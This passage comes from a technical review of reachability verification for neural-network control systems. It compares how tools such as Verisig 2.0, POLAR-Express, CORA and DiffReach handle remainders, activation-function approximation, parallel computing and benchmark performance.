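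p(x) − p(0)/2, with remainder ±p(0)/2

On [−0.3, 0.7], order 1 gives the same line as before, 0.105 + 0.7x with remainder ±0.105. Order 2 gives 0.0735 + 0.58x + 0.3x² with remainder ±0.0735, and at order 4 the remainder is ±0.046. Raising the order therefore reduces the remainder, which it does not do with a Taylor expansion.

Wang and colleagues compared the two bounds on a plant with three state variables and a ReLU controller. With the new bound the analysis took 1.8 seconds instead of 7.1, and the flowpipes were tighter.

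### Symbolic remainders, preconditioning and shrink wrapping compared

All three techniques try to stop a tool from repeatedly enclosing the error in a box. They differ in what they store.

A symbolic remainder stores each error in its own box, together with the matrix that has acted on it since. This requires no matrix inversion or choice of axes, so it avoids the parallelepiped method's problem with nearly parallel axes. However, the list of boxes and matrices grows with every step, which is acceptable for four layers but not for thousands of integration steps, unless the tool occasionally merges old entries.

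Preconditioning merges all the errors into one box along well-chosen axes, so its storage stays constant. How much precision this loses depends on the system. Suppose a solver rotates a set by 45 degrees eight times, and each step adds an error of ±δ in both coordinates. Ordinary interval arithmetic accumulates about ±36δ. Symbolic remainders and QR preconditioning both accumulate about ±9.7δ, so a single box is as precise as eight separate ones when the system only rotates. When the system also shears or stretches the set, the single box generally loses more precision.

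Unlike the other two methods, shrink wrapping turns the error into a variable of the polynomial. This helps with nonlinear terms, as in Bünger's squaring example, where a symbolic remainder would do no better than an ordinary one. However, shrink wrapping loses the link to the initial state and, with Verisig 2.0's box rule, also loses the correlations between the state variables.

The techniques can be combined because they apply at different points in the loop. POLAR turns its symbolic remainder into an ordinary interval at the end of the network. A tool could carry that interval through the plant with QR preconditioning and absorb it by shrink wrapping when it becomes too large. The POLAR papers do not test this combination.

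Adding Verisig 2.0's preconditioning at each layer would probably not help. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, tested a similar step in a tool that already stores each error with its matrix. To limit storage, the tool encloses the smallest errors in a box at each layer, and they tried rotating that box first to make it tighter. This never worked, and it made the results clearly worse on one overtrained classifier. Each neuron's new error starts out parallel to an axis, so an unrotated box already fits it exactly. The same reasoning counts against rotating the remainders inside Verisig 2.0.

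### Enclosing a range or enclosing a map

Wang and colleagues divide verification tools into those that compute a range enclosure of the network and those that compute a functional enclosure. A range enclosure is a set that contains all the network's outputs, while a functional enclosure bounds the output separately for each starting state, as p(x) + I does.

A functional enclosure can give a much tighter next state than a range enclosure, even when it allows a wider range of outputs. For the earlier controller that outputs −x, the exact output range [−1, 1] gives a computed next state of [−2, 2]. The functional enclosure −x ± 0.1 has the wider range [−1.1, 1.1] but gives a next state of [−0.1, 0.1].

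Wang and colleagues put Verisig 2.0 and their own tool in the functional group, and CORA, JuliaReach and several others in the range group. Some range methods preserve part of the dependence, so the boundary between the groups is not sharp. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, treats one step of plant and controller as a single function and bounds its output over a box. The two occurrences of x can cancel within the step, but only a box passes to the next step, so the wrapping effect returns.

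### How other tools carry their sets

CORA, a MATLAB tool for reachability analysis, uses polynomial zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number in [−1, 1], so it can be slanted but always has flat sides. A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of these numbers. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example

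(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁

The factors α can occur in several terms and serve as a Taylor model's symbols. Each β occurs only once and represents error. A Taylor model's remainder is a box, but the β terms together form a zonotope, which can be slanted. CORA stores this zonotope permanently, whereas POLAR stores error as a matrix times a box, which is also a zonotope, only until the end of the network.

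CORA fits a quadratic polynomial to each neuron's activation function and adds a bound on the error. It can find the quadratic by regression on ten sample points, by Taylor expansion or, for ReLU, from a formula. On [−0.3, 0.7] the formula gives 0.7(x + 0.3)², whose error has a half-width of about 0.060, compared with 0.0735 for the Bernstein polynomial of the same order. Kochdumper and colleagues found that regression usually beats Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh. The number of terms grows with every layer, so CORA has to merge some of them in deep networks.

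JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and ordinary zonotopes for the network, which means converting between them at every control step. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, work through the pair

0.6x₁² − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 1.7 and 0.6x₂² + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 1.2

The linear terms carry over exactly. Each square lies between 0 and 1, so 0.6x₁² becomes 0.3 ± 0.3, and likewise for 0.6x₂². The zonotope is therefore

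2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3 and 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ ± 0.3

Converting the zonotope back to a Taylor model loses nothing more, because a linear part plus a box fits the form of a Taylor model. JuliaReach gives the network the zonotope but keeps the state's original Taylor model for the plant, and replaces only the control inputs. This avoids losing the state's curvature at every control step.

The state variables therefore remain correlated, but the inputs receive their own symbols and lose their dependence on the state. The method would still overestimate the reachable set for the controller that outputs −x. Schilling and colleagues had to split the starting set of a unicycle model into 24 boxes to verify it, because the zonotopes were too coarse for its controller.

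CROWN-Reach takes its network bounds from CROWN, a method that encloses a whole network between two linear functions of its inputs. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each activation function with straight lines above and below it. Since it has already processed the later layers, it can choose which line to use according to the sign of the weight that follows. CROWN-Reach combines these bounds symbolically with Flow*'s Taylor models for the plant (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). It also splits the starting set where the result is too loose.

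This differs from the combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* that Wang and colleagues use as a baseline, which passes only an interval to the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* gives an exact connection between CROWN's bounds and Taylor models. If the upper and lower functions have the same slope, they form a linear Taylor model. For example, the bounds −x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.1 are the Taylor model −x ± 0.1. Requiring equal slopes can loosen the bounds, and a linear model cannot follow the network's curvature, but the calculation avoids high-order polynomials in the network.

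The tool immrax (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2024) mostly works with boxes. For a plant with n state variables, it solves one differential equation in 2n variables, the lower and upper limits of a box, and a single solution encloses all trajectories. It uses JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, so it runs on graphics processors and can differentiate the bounds with respect to the controller's parameters. A designer can therefore train a controller to have tight bounds.

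Boxes bring back the wrapping effect, and one way to reduce it is to use more, smaller boxes. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) encloses the current set in a box at each control step, divides the box into equal parts and computes CROWN bounds for each part. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax also has a newer algorithm that uses slanted polytopes instead of boxes. They add that immrax assumes the controller acts continuously instead of holding its output for a control step, so its proofs apply to a slightly different closed loop.

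Iraky and Sogokon's TERA (July 2026), a Taylor-model framework in Python, includes shrink wrapping but does not yet handle network controllers.

### Chebyshev polynomials instead of Taylor expansions

Xie and Alanwar (November 2026) keep the polynomial zonotopes and change only the polynomial that replaces each activation function. They use a Chebyshev interpolant, which matches the function at several points spread across the interval, rather than a Taylor polynomial, which matches it at one. This keeps the largest error close to the smallest that any polynomial of that degree can achieve.

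The difference is greatest on wide intervals. Extended to complex numbers, the sigmoid becomes infinite at ±πi, so its Taylor series around zero diverges beyond a distance of π. Xie and Alanwar prove that for functions of this kind, raising the Taylor degree cannot push the verifiable half-width past that distance. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, although wider intervals need higher degrees. The largest errors for the sigmoid on [−4, 4] are:

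| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 · 10⁻¹¹ |

Chebyshev polynomials also help on narrow intervals. The standard derivative bound on their error is 2ᴺ times smaller than the Taylor bound of the same degree N. For the tanh neuron on [−0.3, 0.7], this reduces the error bound for a quadratic from 0.042 to 0.0104.

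The gain in a closed loop is much smaller. Xie and Alanwar measured the largest starting set that each method could handle through the end of the run at degree 4. For TORA, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside, the Taylor version handled 76 times the published half-width with a sigmoid controller, and the Chebyshev version handled 102 times. With a tanh controller, the figures were 108 and 181. For adaptive cruise control, the Chebyshev version's advantage was only 5 percent. On two oscillators without a neural network, one of them with a sigmoid in its damping, the Chebyshev version produced a proof where the Taylor version returned Unknown.

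On the four network benchmarks that Xie and Alanwar ran, the Taylor and Chebyshev methods agreed to eight significant digits at the published starting sets, so the activation functions' error is evidently not the obstacle there. The comparison also depends on how tightly each method bounds its error. When Xie and Alanwar tightened the Taylor version's remainders, the Chebyshev advantage on some loops without networks fell from 33–38 percent to 9–22 percent.

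The proofs cover a discrete-time version of each plant, computed with a fixed Runge–Kutta formula. To cover the continuous motion, the tool would also have to bound that formula's error and enclose the states between steps.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the remaining limit to the tool enclosing the error in an axis-aligned box at every step. On the loop with the sigmoid in its damping, both versions blew up at high degrees once this box was about 1 wide, although the true reachable set was shrinking to a point. They propose passing the error from step to step along axes from a QR factorization, as Lohner did in the 1980s, but leave this to future work.

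## How far does parallel computing extend the method to larger networks?

Carrying polynomials through a network takes much more computing time than carrying intervals, so Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express spread the work over several processor cores. This makes some verifications three or four times faster but barely speeds up others, and it does little to reduce the computing time needed for plants with many state variables.

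### What can run at the same time

A tool can process all the neurons in a layer in parallel. Once it has the Taylor models of the pre-activations, it can expand each neuron's tanh independently, so 40 cores can work on 40 neurons.

The layers must be computed in order, because each pre-activation in the second layer is a weighted sum of all the outputs of the first. Integrating the plant requires the network's output, and the next control step depends on the result of that integration. Benchmark B5 has three state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Wang and colleagues run it for ten control steps, so however many cores the machine has, it must work through 40 layers, counting the output layers, and ten plant integrations in sequence.

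In Verisig 2.0, Ivanov and colleagues parallelize only line 5 of their algorithm, which expands the activation functions. The weighted sums (line 3), preconditioning (line 4), recomposition (line 6) and plant integration remain serial. A tool could also distribute lines 3 and 6, because each neuron's weighted sum depends only on the previous layer, and its recomposition only on its own expansion and the shared right factor. Preconditioning is harder to divide because the QR factorization uses the linear terms of all the neurons together.

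The weighted sums take up a larger share of the work as networks get wider. A layer of m neurons with m inputs has to scale and add m² polynomials, but it expands only m activation functions. Doubling the width therefore doubles the work of expanding the activation functions (line 5) and quadruples the work of computing the weighted sums (line 3).

### Verisig 2.0 on 1 and 40 cores

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up to expect when only part of a program runs in parallel. If a fraction p of the one-core time T₁ divides perfectly among N cores and the rest does not divide at all, the time on N cores is

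T_N = T₁ · (1 − p + p/N)

Two timings are enough to solve for p:

p = (1 − T_N/T₁) / (1 − 1/N)

With a sigmoid controller, B5 took 196 seconds on one core and 51 seconds on 40 cores. This gives p = (1 − 0.260)/0.975 ≈ 0.76, so about 76 percent of the work ran in parallel. The other 24 percent takes 47 seconds on any number of cores, which limits the speed-up to 1/0.24, or about fourfold. By the same formula, ten cores would take about 62 seconds, and going from 40 cores to 80 would save only about two seconds.

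The table applies this calculation to seven of the cases that Ivanov and colleagues timed.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | 1 core | 40 cores | Parallel share | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5, sigmoid | 3 | 3 × 100 | 196 s | 51 s | 76% | 4.1 |
| Mountain Car, large network | 2 | 2 × 200 | 4,311 s | 1,241 s | 73% | 3.7 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | 1,512 s | 529 s | 67% | 3.0 |
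| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 83 s | 50 s | 41% | 1.7 |
| Quadrotor with planner | 6 | 2 × 20 | 697 s | 636 s | 9% | 1.1 |
| Mountain Car, small network | 2 | 2 × 16 | 52 s | 48 s | 8% | 1.1 |
| F1/10 racing car | 4 | 2 × 64 | 3,654 s | 3,411 s | 7% | 1.07 |

These shares are rough. The formula counts any time cores spend starting up or waiting for each other as serial work, and two timings are not enough to separate this overhead from the actual serial work. It also assumes that all 40 cores are busy, but a layer with 20 neurons can occupy only 20 of them. Correcting for the idle cores changes little (the share for cruise control rises from 67 to 68 percent).

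Ivanov and colleagues explain that parallel computing helps most with wide networks, because the network then takes up more of the total time relative to the plant. The two Mountain Car rows, which share the same plant, support this. But cruise control gained far more with 20 neurons per layer than the racing car did with 64, so width does not explain everything. The cruise-control plant is almost linear, so it is easy to integrate, and its six state variables make each neuron's polynomial slow to compute. The racing car is a hybrid system, and the tool has to compute Taylor models of 21 laser distances before it can start on the network. The quadrotor is also a hybrid system, with a controller that chooses from a finite set of actions. Slow serial work outside the network would explain the racing car and quadrotor results, but the paper gives no breakdown of the times.

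The Mountain Car rows also suggest that the plant isn't the only bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, the estimated serial time rises from about 48 seconds with the small network to 1,162 seconds with the large one, although the plant is the same. Wider reachable sets may have slowed the integration, but the large network also has 156 times as many connections between its hidden layers, so the weighted sums, preconditioning and recomposition probably account for much of the increase. If so, distributing lines 3 and 6 would raise the maximum speedup.

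### POLAR-Express on 12 threads

POLAR-Express computes both the weighted sums and the activation functions in parallel. Wang and colleagues tested it with 12 threads on a six-core processor and timed the network and the plant separately.

| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Network time, 1 thread | Network time, 12 threads | Plant time, 1 thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20 ReLU | 0.09 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |
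| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20 sigmoid | 7.1 s | 3.3 s | 0.8 s |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100 sigmoid | 3.7 s | 4.2 s | 0.02 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 10.1 s | 8.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 5 | 2 × 64 tanh | 25.5 s | 15.8 s | 29.8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 sigmoid | 809 s | 317 s | 198 s |

Parallel computing made the network calculation for the quadrotor 2.6 times faster. The plant calculation still took about 200 seconds, so the whole analysis was only 1.9 times faster, falling from 1,007 seconds to 529. Even if the network calculation took no time, the whole analysis would be only about five times faster. For spacecraft docking, where the plant calculation takes more than half the time, the speedup would be less than twofold.

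Multithreading slowed the analysis of some small networks, because starting and coordinating threads took longer than the calculation. The ReLU controller for B1 took six times as long with 12 threads as with one. Wang and colleagues conclude that multithreading suits higher-dimensional tasks better.

B5 is more surprising, since its layers have 100 neurons and Verisig 2.0 gained more on it than on any other benchmark. The difference seems to come from the time spent per neuron, because slower code leaves more work to divide. Ten control steps with 301 neurons each require 3,010 expansions. POLAR-Express needs about 1.2 milliseconds per expansion on one thread, while the parallel part of Verisig 2.0's time comes to about 49 milliseconds per expansion, assuming it also takes ten steps. On one thread, POLAR-Express still finished B5 in under four seconds, compared with 51 seconds for Verisig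 2.0 on 40 cores of a different machine. The matrix products for symbolic remainders may also have limited POLAR-Express's gain, because the paper does not list them among the parallel steps.

### Wider networks and larger plants

The attitude-control and quadrotor controllers both have three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons, but the quadrotor's network took 80 times as long on one thread. This is partly because its run has 50 control steps instead of 30. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the plant, which has 12 state variables instead of six.

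Widening a network adds polynomials, which can be divided among extra cores. The polynomials don't get larger, because their only variables are the symbols for the starting state. The same is true of adding measurements, such as the racing car's laser distances.

Adding state variables makes every polynomial larger. The number of monomials (terms such as z₁²z₃) in a full polynomial of order 4 rises from 15 with 2 state variables to 210 with 6 and 1,820 with 12.

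Multiplication takes even more work, because every term of one polynomial may have to be multiplied by every term of the other. Multiplying two full polynomials of order 4 takes up to 225 products of terms with 2 variables, 44,100 with 6 and about 3.3 million with 12. The actual number is lower, because many of these products exceed order 4 and go into the remainder, and real polynomials often have missing terms. But going from 2 variables to 12 can increase the work thousands of times, while 40 cores reduce it by a factor of at most 40. Dividing a layer among cores also leaves each neuron's polynomials on a single core, and the plant integration uses equally large polynomials.

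For a fixed order, this growth is polynomial rather than exponential. At order 4, the number of monomials rises roughly with the fourth power of n. Lowering the order reduces the number of monomials but enlarges the remainder. With 12 variables, order 3 needs at most 455 monomials and order 2 at most 91. Wang and colleagues name the number of state variables, the length of the control step and the number of steps as three key obstacles to larger problems.

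### Splitting the starting set

Dividing the starting set into pieces creates work that is much easier to share among processors, because each piece can be verified from the first control step to the last without exchanging data with the others. The union of their reachable sets covers everything reachable from the original set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) divides this job between a partitioner, which chooses the pieces, and a propagator, which computes bounds for each. The partitioner may use a uniform grid or let simulations guide the cuts, and it can call the propagator repeatedly to refine the result.

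If a set needs splitting anyway, giving each piece its own core is far more efficient than dividing the layers among cores. Verifying 40 starting boxes for the racing car one after another, using 40 cores for each, would take 40 · 3,411 seconds, or about 38 hours. Verifying all 40 at once, with one core each, would take about an hour if the boxes take equally long and the machine has enough memory. Even for B5, where Verisig 2.0's parallel code works best, the same change would cut the time from 34 minutes to just over three minutes.

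However, the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of uncertain coordinates. Halving each of twelve coordinates gives 4,096 pieces, which 40 cores would process in 103 rounds. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) presents a related method that divides the whole state space into cells and trains small local networks. On a chain of integrators, a simple linear plant, its number of cells and running time also rose exponentially with the dimension. The method can process cells in parallel, but that divides the time only by the number of cores. Likewise, 40 cores would reduce the earlier estimate for one square centimetre of quadcopter starting positions from 34 years to about ten months.

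Tools therefore mainly split the coordinates that matter. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, CROWN-Reach divided the six uncertain coordinates of a quadrotor into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 1,024 pieces. Dividing every coordinate into eight would have produced 262,144. Verifying the 1,024 pieces in parallel took 3,466 seconds, whereas CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, verified the same quadrotor in 33 seconds. Splitting a set into many pieces can take much longer than representing it more precisely.

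JuliaReach divided the starting set for TORA's ReLU controller into 240 boxes and analyzed them one at a time, taking 66 seconds in total. Running the boxes in parallel on 40 cores could cut this to under two seconds. The way a controller is trained also affects how many pieces a tool needs. For a robot navigating around an obstacle, CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces with an ordinary controller but only 25 with one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

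If the set is split only at the start, the pieces may stretch later. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* avoids this by dividing the set again at every step. It uses coarse pieces for the network bounds and finer ones for the plant, so several plant calculations use the same run of CROWN. The drawback for parallel computing is that the pieces have to be recombined at each step.

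### Graphics processors

A graphics processor has thousands of small arithmetic units that apply the same operation to large arrays of numbers. It works best when the program fixes the shape of those arrays in advance. Ordinary Taylor models suit it badly because each polynomial is a list of monomials whose length depends on the order, the number of variables and which terms occur.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, which appeared in May 2026, avoids this by giving every Taylor model the same shape. Its tool, DiffReach, uses one of two forms:

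c + Az + I, or c + Az + Bτz + I

Here z lists the n state symbols and time, τ is the time within the current integration step, c is a vector of constants, and A and B are matrices with n rows and n + 1 columns. The second form is nearly quadratic. It includes products of time with each symbol, so the linear dependence on the starting state can change during a step. It has no products of two state symbols, such as z₁z₂, so the curvature of the set goes into the remainder.

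For 12 state variables, the linear form has 168 coefficients and the near-quadratic form has 324, while ordinary order-4 polynomials in the same symbols would have up to 28,560. Every operation becomes a multiplication of matrices of known size, and the processor can handle many starting sets at once.

DiffReach uses CROWN to bound the network because propagating linear Taylor models through it would give bounds that are too loose. CROWN requires a box as input, but the current set may be slanted, so DiffReach adds the formula c + Az + r, where r is the remainder, as a linear layer in front of the network. The new inputs z and r fill a box, so CROWN can bound the network without losing the slant. If the set has the near-quadratic form, DiffReach first encloses the extra term in an interval.

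The results come from a single Nvidia RTX 4090. On 128 starting sets and a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times faster than a standard CROWN analysis. Its bounds were slightly looser because it does not bound all the time steps jointly. Splitting a set into eight pieces reduced the volume of the result from 92 to 28 and increased the time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds.

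Increasing the system from one quadrotor with 12 state variables to six coupled quadrotors with 72 raised the running time from 0.14 to 0.20 seconds. At order 4, each polynomial in 72 variables could have 1.28 million monomials. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range of positions in 100,000 simulations. These results are strong evidence that the plant calculation scales, but the paper mentions no neural controller in this test.

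The low order reduces precision. For a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables, the computed range of the hand was 0.84 by 1.23, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 in simulations. Splitting the set into 512 pieces took seven times as long and only reduced the range to 0.74 by 0.90. Even 512 pieces are too few to halve the uncertainty in all ten joint velocities. Long runs are harder still. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, 42 percent of the runs at up to five times the usual horizon became unstable and produced infinitely large reachable sets. Splitting the set eight ways reduced this to 24 percent.

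Tighter error bounds can recover some of the lost precision without a higher order. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a linear approximation by moving from its centre to any other point one coordinate at a time, so each second derivative needs a bound only over the coordinates that have already moved. For the function x₁x₂² with both variables in [−1, 1], the usual interval formula around zero gives an error bound of ±3, while this method gives the exact range, ±1.

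Fang and colleagues use these bounds to compute controllers for systems with up to 168 state variables, at rates of up to 67 per second. But their neural networks model the plant, and the controller is a set of feedback matrices, so these speeds do not apply directly to verifying a neural controller.

None of this work yet demonstrates the method on much larger controllers. DiffReach's neural controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, smaller than the two layers of 200 that Verisig 2.0 handled in 2021, and its developers did not compare it with Verisig 2.0 or POLAR-Express. CROWN-Reach computes its network bounds on GPUs and its Taylor models on CPU threads, and Sasaki and colleagues write that the bounds can scale to very large networks. But the networks in their 2026 competition had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, so the benchmarks do not test that scaling in a closed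 loop.

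## How well do these methods perform in tests?

Two papers, each by the developers of one of the main tools, compare these tools on a common set of benchmarks. Developers also run their own tools in a yearly competition, which has used a shared machine since 2023.

### Verisig 2.0 against three other tools

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on ten benchmarks, seven of them with two controllers, for a total of 17 cases. The controllers have 2 to 21 inputs and 16 to 200 neurons per hidden layer. In most cases the task is to prove that every trajectory from a small starting box reaches a goal set. They compared Verisig 2.0 with the earlier Verisig, ReachNN* and NNV, a MATLAB tool that encloses a network's outputs in polytopes called star sets. They ran every test on one server with Intel Xeon Gold 6248 processors and an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card.

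The table gives the times in seconds. A dash means that the tool cannot handle the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Controller | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig | ReachNN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 × 20 tanh | 38 | 48 | Crashed | Unknown |
| B1 | 2 × 20 sigmoid | 40 | 49 | Unknown | 69 |
| B2 | 2 × 20 tanh | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| B2 | 2 × 20 sigmoid | 6 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
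| B3 | 2 × 20 tanh | 32 | 43 | 98 | 128 |
| B3 | 2 × 20 sigmoid | 36 | 47 | 98 | 130 |
| B4 | 2 × 20 tanh | 9 | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| B4 | 2 × 20 sigmoid | 10 | 12 | 24 | 20 |
| B5 | 3 × 100 tanh | 48 | 168 | Unknown | Unknown |
| B5 | 3 × 100 sigmoid | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| TORA | 3 × 20 tanh | 43 | 70 | 134 | 2,524 |
| TORA | 3 × 20 sigmoid | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 3 × 20 tanh | 529 | 1,512 | Unknown | Crashed |
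| Mountain Car | 2 × 16 sigmoid | 48 | 52 | 33 | – |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200 sigmoid | 1,241 | 4,311 | Unknown | – |
| Quadrotor with planner | 2 × 20 tanh | 636 | 697 | 703 | – |
| F1/10 racing car | 2 × 64 tanh | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | – |

Verisig 2.0 proved or disproved the property in 16 of the 17 cases, and the earlier Verisig did so in 11. ReachNN* did so in nine of the 13 cases it could attempt. NNV crashed on two of the same 13 and returned Unknown on the other 11. Ivanov and colleagues explain that NNV's star sets work well for ReLU networks, but none of these controllers uses ReLU.

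Verisig 2.0 returned Unknown on B2 with the tanh controller, as did every other tool. It was slower than ReachNN* on B5 with the sigmoid controller, and 15 seconds slower than the earlier Verisig on the Mountain Car network. Ivanov and colleagues point out that this network is so small that analyzing the plant takes most of the time. That explains why better network code could not help much, but not why the new tool was slower.

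The strongest results are the five cases that Verisig 2.0 verified and the earlier Verisig did not: both B1 controllers, B5 with tanh, cruise control and the large Mountain Car network. Extra cores cannot turn an Unknown result into a proof, so these cases show a real gain in precision, except for the B1 case where the earlier tool crashed. The size of that gain is harder to judge because it depends on how tightly the goal set fits around the trajectories. For B5 with tanh, the goal set is only 0.05 by 0.02, and the paper does not explain how the goal sets were chosen.

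### The 21-fold and 268-fold speed-ups

The Verisig 2.0 paper's abstract reports speed-ups of up to 21 times over the earlier Verisig and 268 times over another tool. The first figure comes from B5 with the sigmoid controller, where the earlier Verisig took 1,063 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 51. But Verisig 2.0 used 40 cores, and the earlier Verisig cannot run in parallel. On one core, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds, so it was about 5.4 times as fast without parallel computing.

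The largest speed-up over the earlier Verisig, on B5, also seems to be for disproving that the controller reaches its goal rather than proving it. A caption in the paper notes that the goal is not reached in this case, and Wang and colleagues later obtained the same result. The computation is much the same either way.

The 268-fold figure compares 50 seconds with the 13,402 seconds that ReachNN* needed for TORA with the sigmoid controller. On one core, the ratio is about 161. Using 40 cores is easier to defend here because ReachNN* is optimized for graphics processors, and the server had one. The result also depends heavily on the benchmark. TORA has four inputs, while B1 to B5 have two or three, and the extra inputs greatly enlarge ReachNN*'s sampling grid. Even between the two TORA controllers, ReachNN*'s running time differed by a factor of five.

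Typical gains are much smaller than the largest ones. The table below covers the cases that both tools settled.

| Speed-up of Verisig 2.0 | 40 cores | 1 core |
|---|---|---|
| Over Verisig, median of 11 cases | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Over Verisig, largest | 21 (B5, sigmoid) | 14 (racing car) |
| Over ReachNN*, median of 9 cases | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Over ReachNN*, largest | 268 (TORA, sigmoid) | 161 (TORA, sigmoid) |

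The racing car is arguably a stronger result than B5. Its running time fell from over 14 hours to about one hour on a single core, and using 40 cores hardly reduced it further. One possible reason for the drop is that the car is a hybrid system. A wide set can meet several switching conditions at once, and the tool then has to follow every branch, so a tighter set saves much computation.

That explanation is only a guess, because the tests do not separate the effects of preconditioning, shrink wrapping and new code.

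### Wider networks on Mountain Car

Mountain Car is the only benchmark in the paper that tests both a narrow network and a much wider one on the same plant. Increasing the width from 16 to 200 neurons per layer made verification take 26 times as long on 40 cores and 83 times as long on one core. The earlier version of Verisig reached a definite result for the narrow network but returned Unknown for the wide one.

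Ivanov and colleagues observed faster remainder growth with the larger network, even though each shrink wrapping resets the remainder to zero. The true reachable sets may also differ between the two controllers, so a cleaner test would use several networks of different widths that all imitate the same controller.

### The comparison with POLAR-Express

Wang and colleagues repeated most of these benchmarks in 2023 and added ReLU controllers and three harder tasks. They compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives, including Verisig 2.0, on a machine with a six-core Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. POLAR-Express ran with 12 threads, and Verisig 2.0 also ran with multiple threads.

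POLAR-Express settled all 30 cases. Verisig 2.0 could handle only the 18 cases without ReLU, and it settled 14 of them. The table gives total times in seconds for some of the cases.

| Benchmark | POLAR-Express | Verisig 2.0 | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2, tanh | 1.8 | Unknown | Crashed | Unknown |
| B3, sigmoid | 4.1 | 38 | 2.6 | 17.5 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 0.52 | 24 | 2.7 | 19.5 |
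| Adaptive cruise control | 2.75 | 1,980 | 3.7 | Unknown |
| Quadrotor with planner | 13.1 | 961 | – | – |
| Attitude control | 8.6 | Unknown | 1.9 | 19.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | 45.5 | Unknown | 33.5 | 37.3 |
| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 529 | Unknown | Unsound | Unknown |

POLAR-Express was about 720 times faster than Verisig 2.0 on cruise control and 73 times faster on the quadrotor with a planner, whose controller imitates model-predictive control (which plans several steps ahead). These are again extreme cases. Over the 14 cases that both tools settled, the median speed-up was about 22 times and the smallest was 8 times.

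Judging by a rough check against published times, poor tuning cannot explain most of the difference in speed between Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express. Ivanov and colleagues reported that Verisig 2.0 needed 529 seconds for cruise control with 40 cores on a much larger machine. POLAR-Express would still be about 190 times faster than that, and about 49 times faster than the published time for the quadrotor with a planner. The settings did matter, though, because Verisig 2.0 solved TORA with the sigmoid controller in half its published time on the smaller machine.

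On the small plants, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express differed mainly in speed. Wang and colleagues report that the two tools' reachable sets almost coincide there, so Verisig 2.0's combination of preconditioning and shrink wrapping was about as precise as POLAR-Express's symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials, but much slower. The exception is B2 with the tanh controller, where Verisig 2.0 returned Unknown. POLAR-Express proved the property, and both papers use the same starting box and goal, so the Unknown came from an over-approximation that was too large.

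Precision also differed on larger plants. Verisig 2.0 ran for 21 minutes on attitude control and 56 minutes on docking, and its sets became too wide in both tests. On the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables, it failed after five hours without completing the first of 50 control steps. This last result was Unknown because the computation was too heavy, so it can't be used to judge how tight the later sets would have been.

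CORA was faster than POLAR-Express on B3, attitude control and docking, although POLAR-Express was the most efficient tool overall according to the abstract. CORA's times on B5 and the large quadrotor should not count, because the sets it produced there did not agree with the other tools or with simulations.

The comparison also left out the two cases on which Verisig 2.0 had taken longest in 2021, the racing car and the wide Mountain Car network, so it does not show how POLAR-Express performs with 21 laser distances or with layers of 200 neurons. It omitted ReachNN* as well, which several of the same researchers had developed and whose sampling approach they now regard as superseded.

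### Rivals' tools and different goals

In both papers, the developers of one tool also ran the competing tools. People know their own software better, which matters because these tools have many settings, such as the polynomial order and the time step. Wang and colleagues tuned each tool for each benchmark and describe an Unknown as the result with the best setting they could find, but another user might find a better one.

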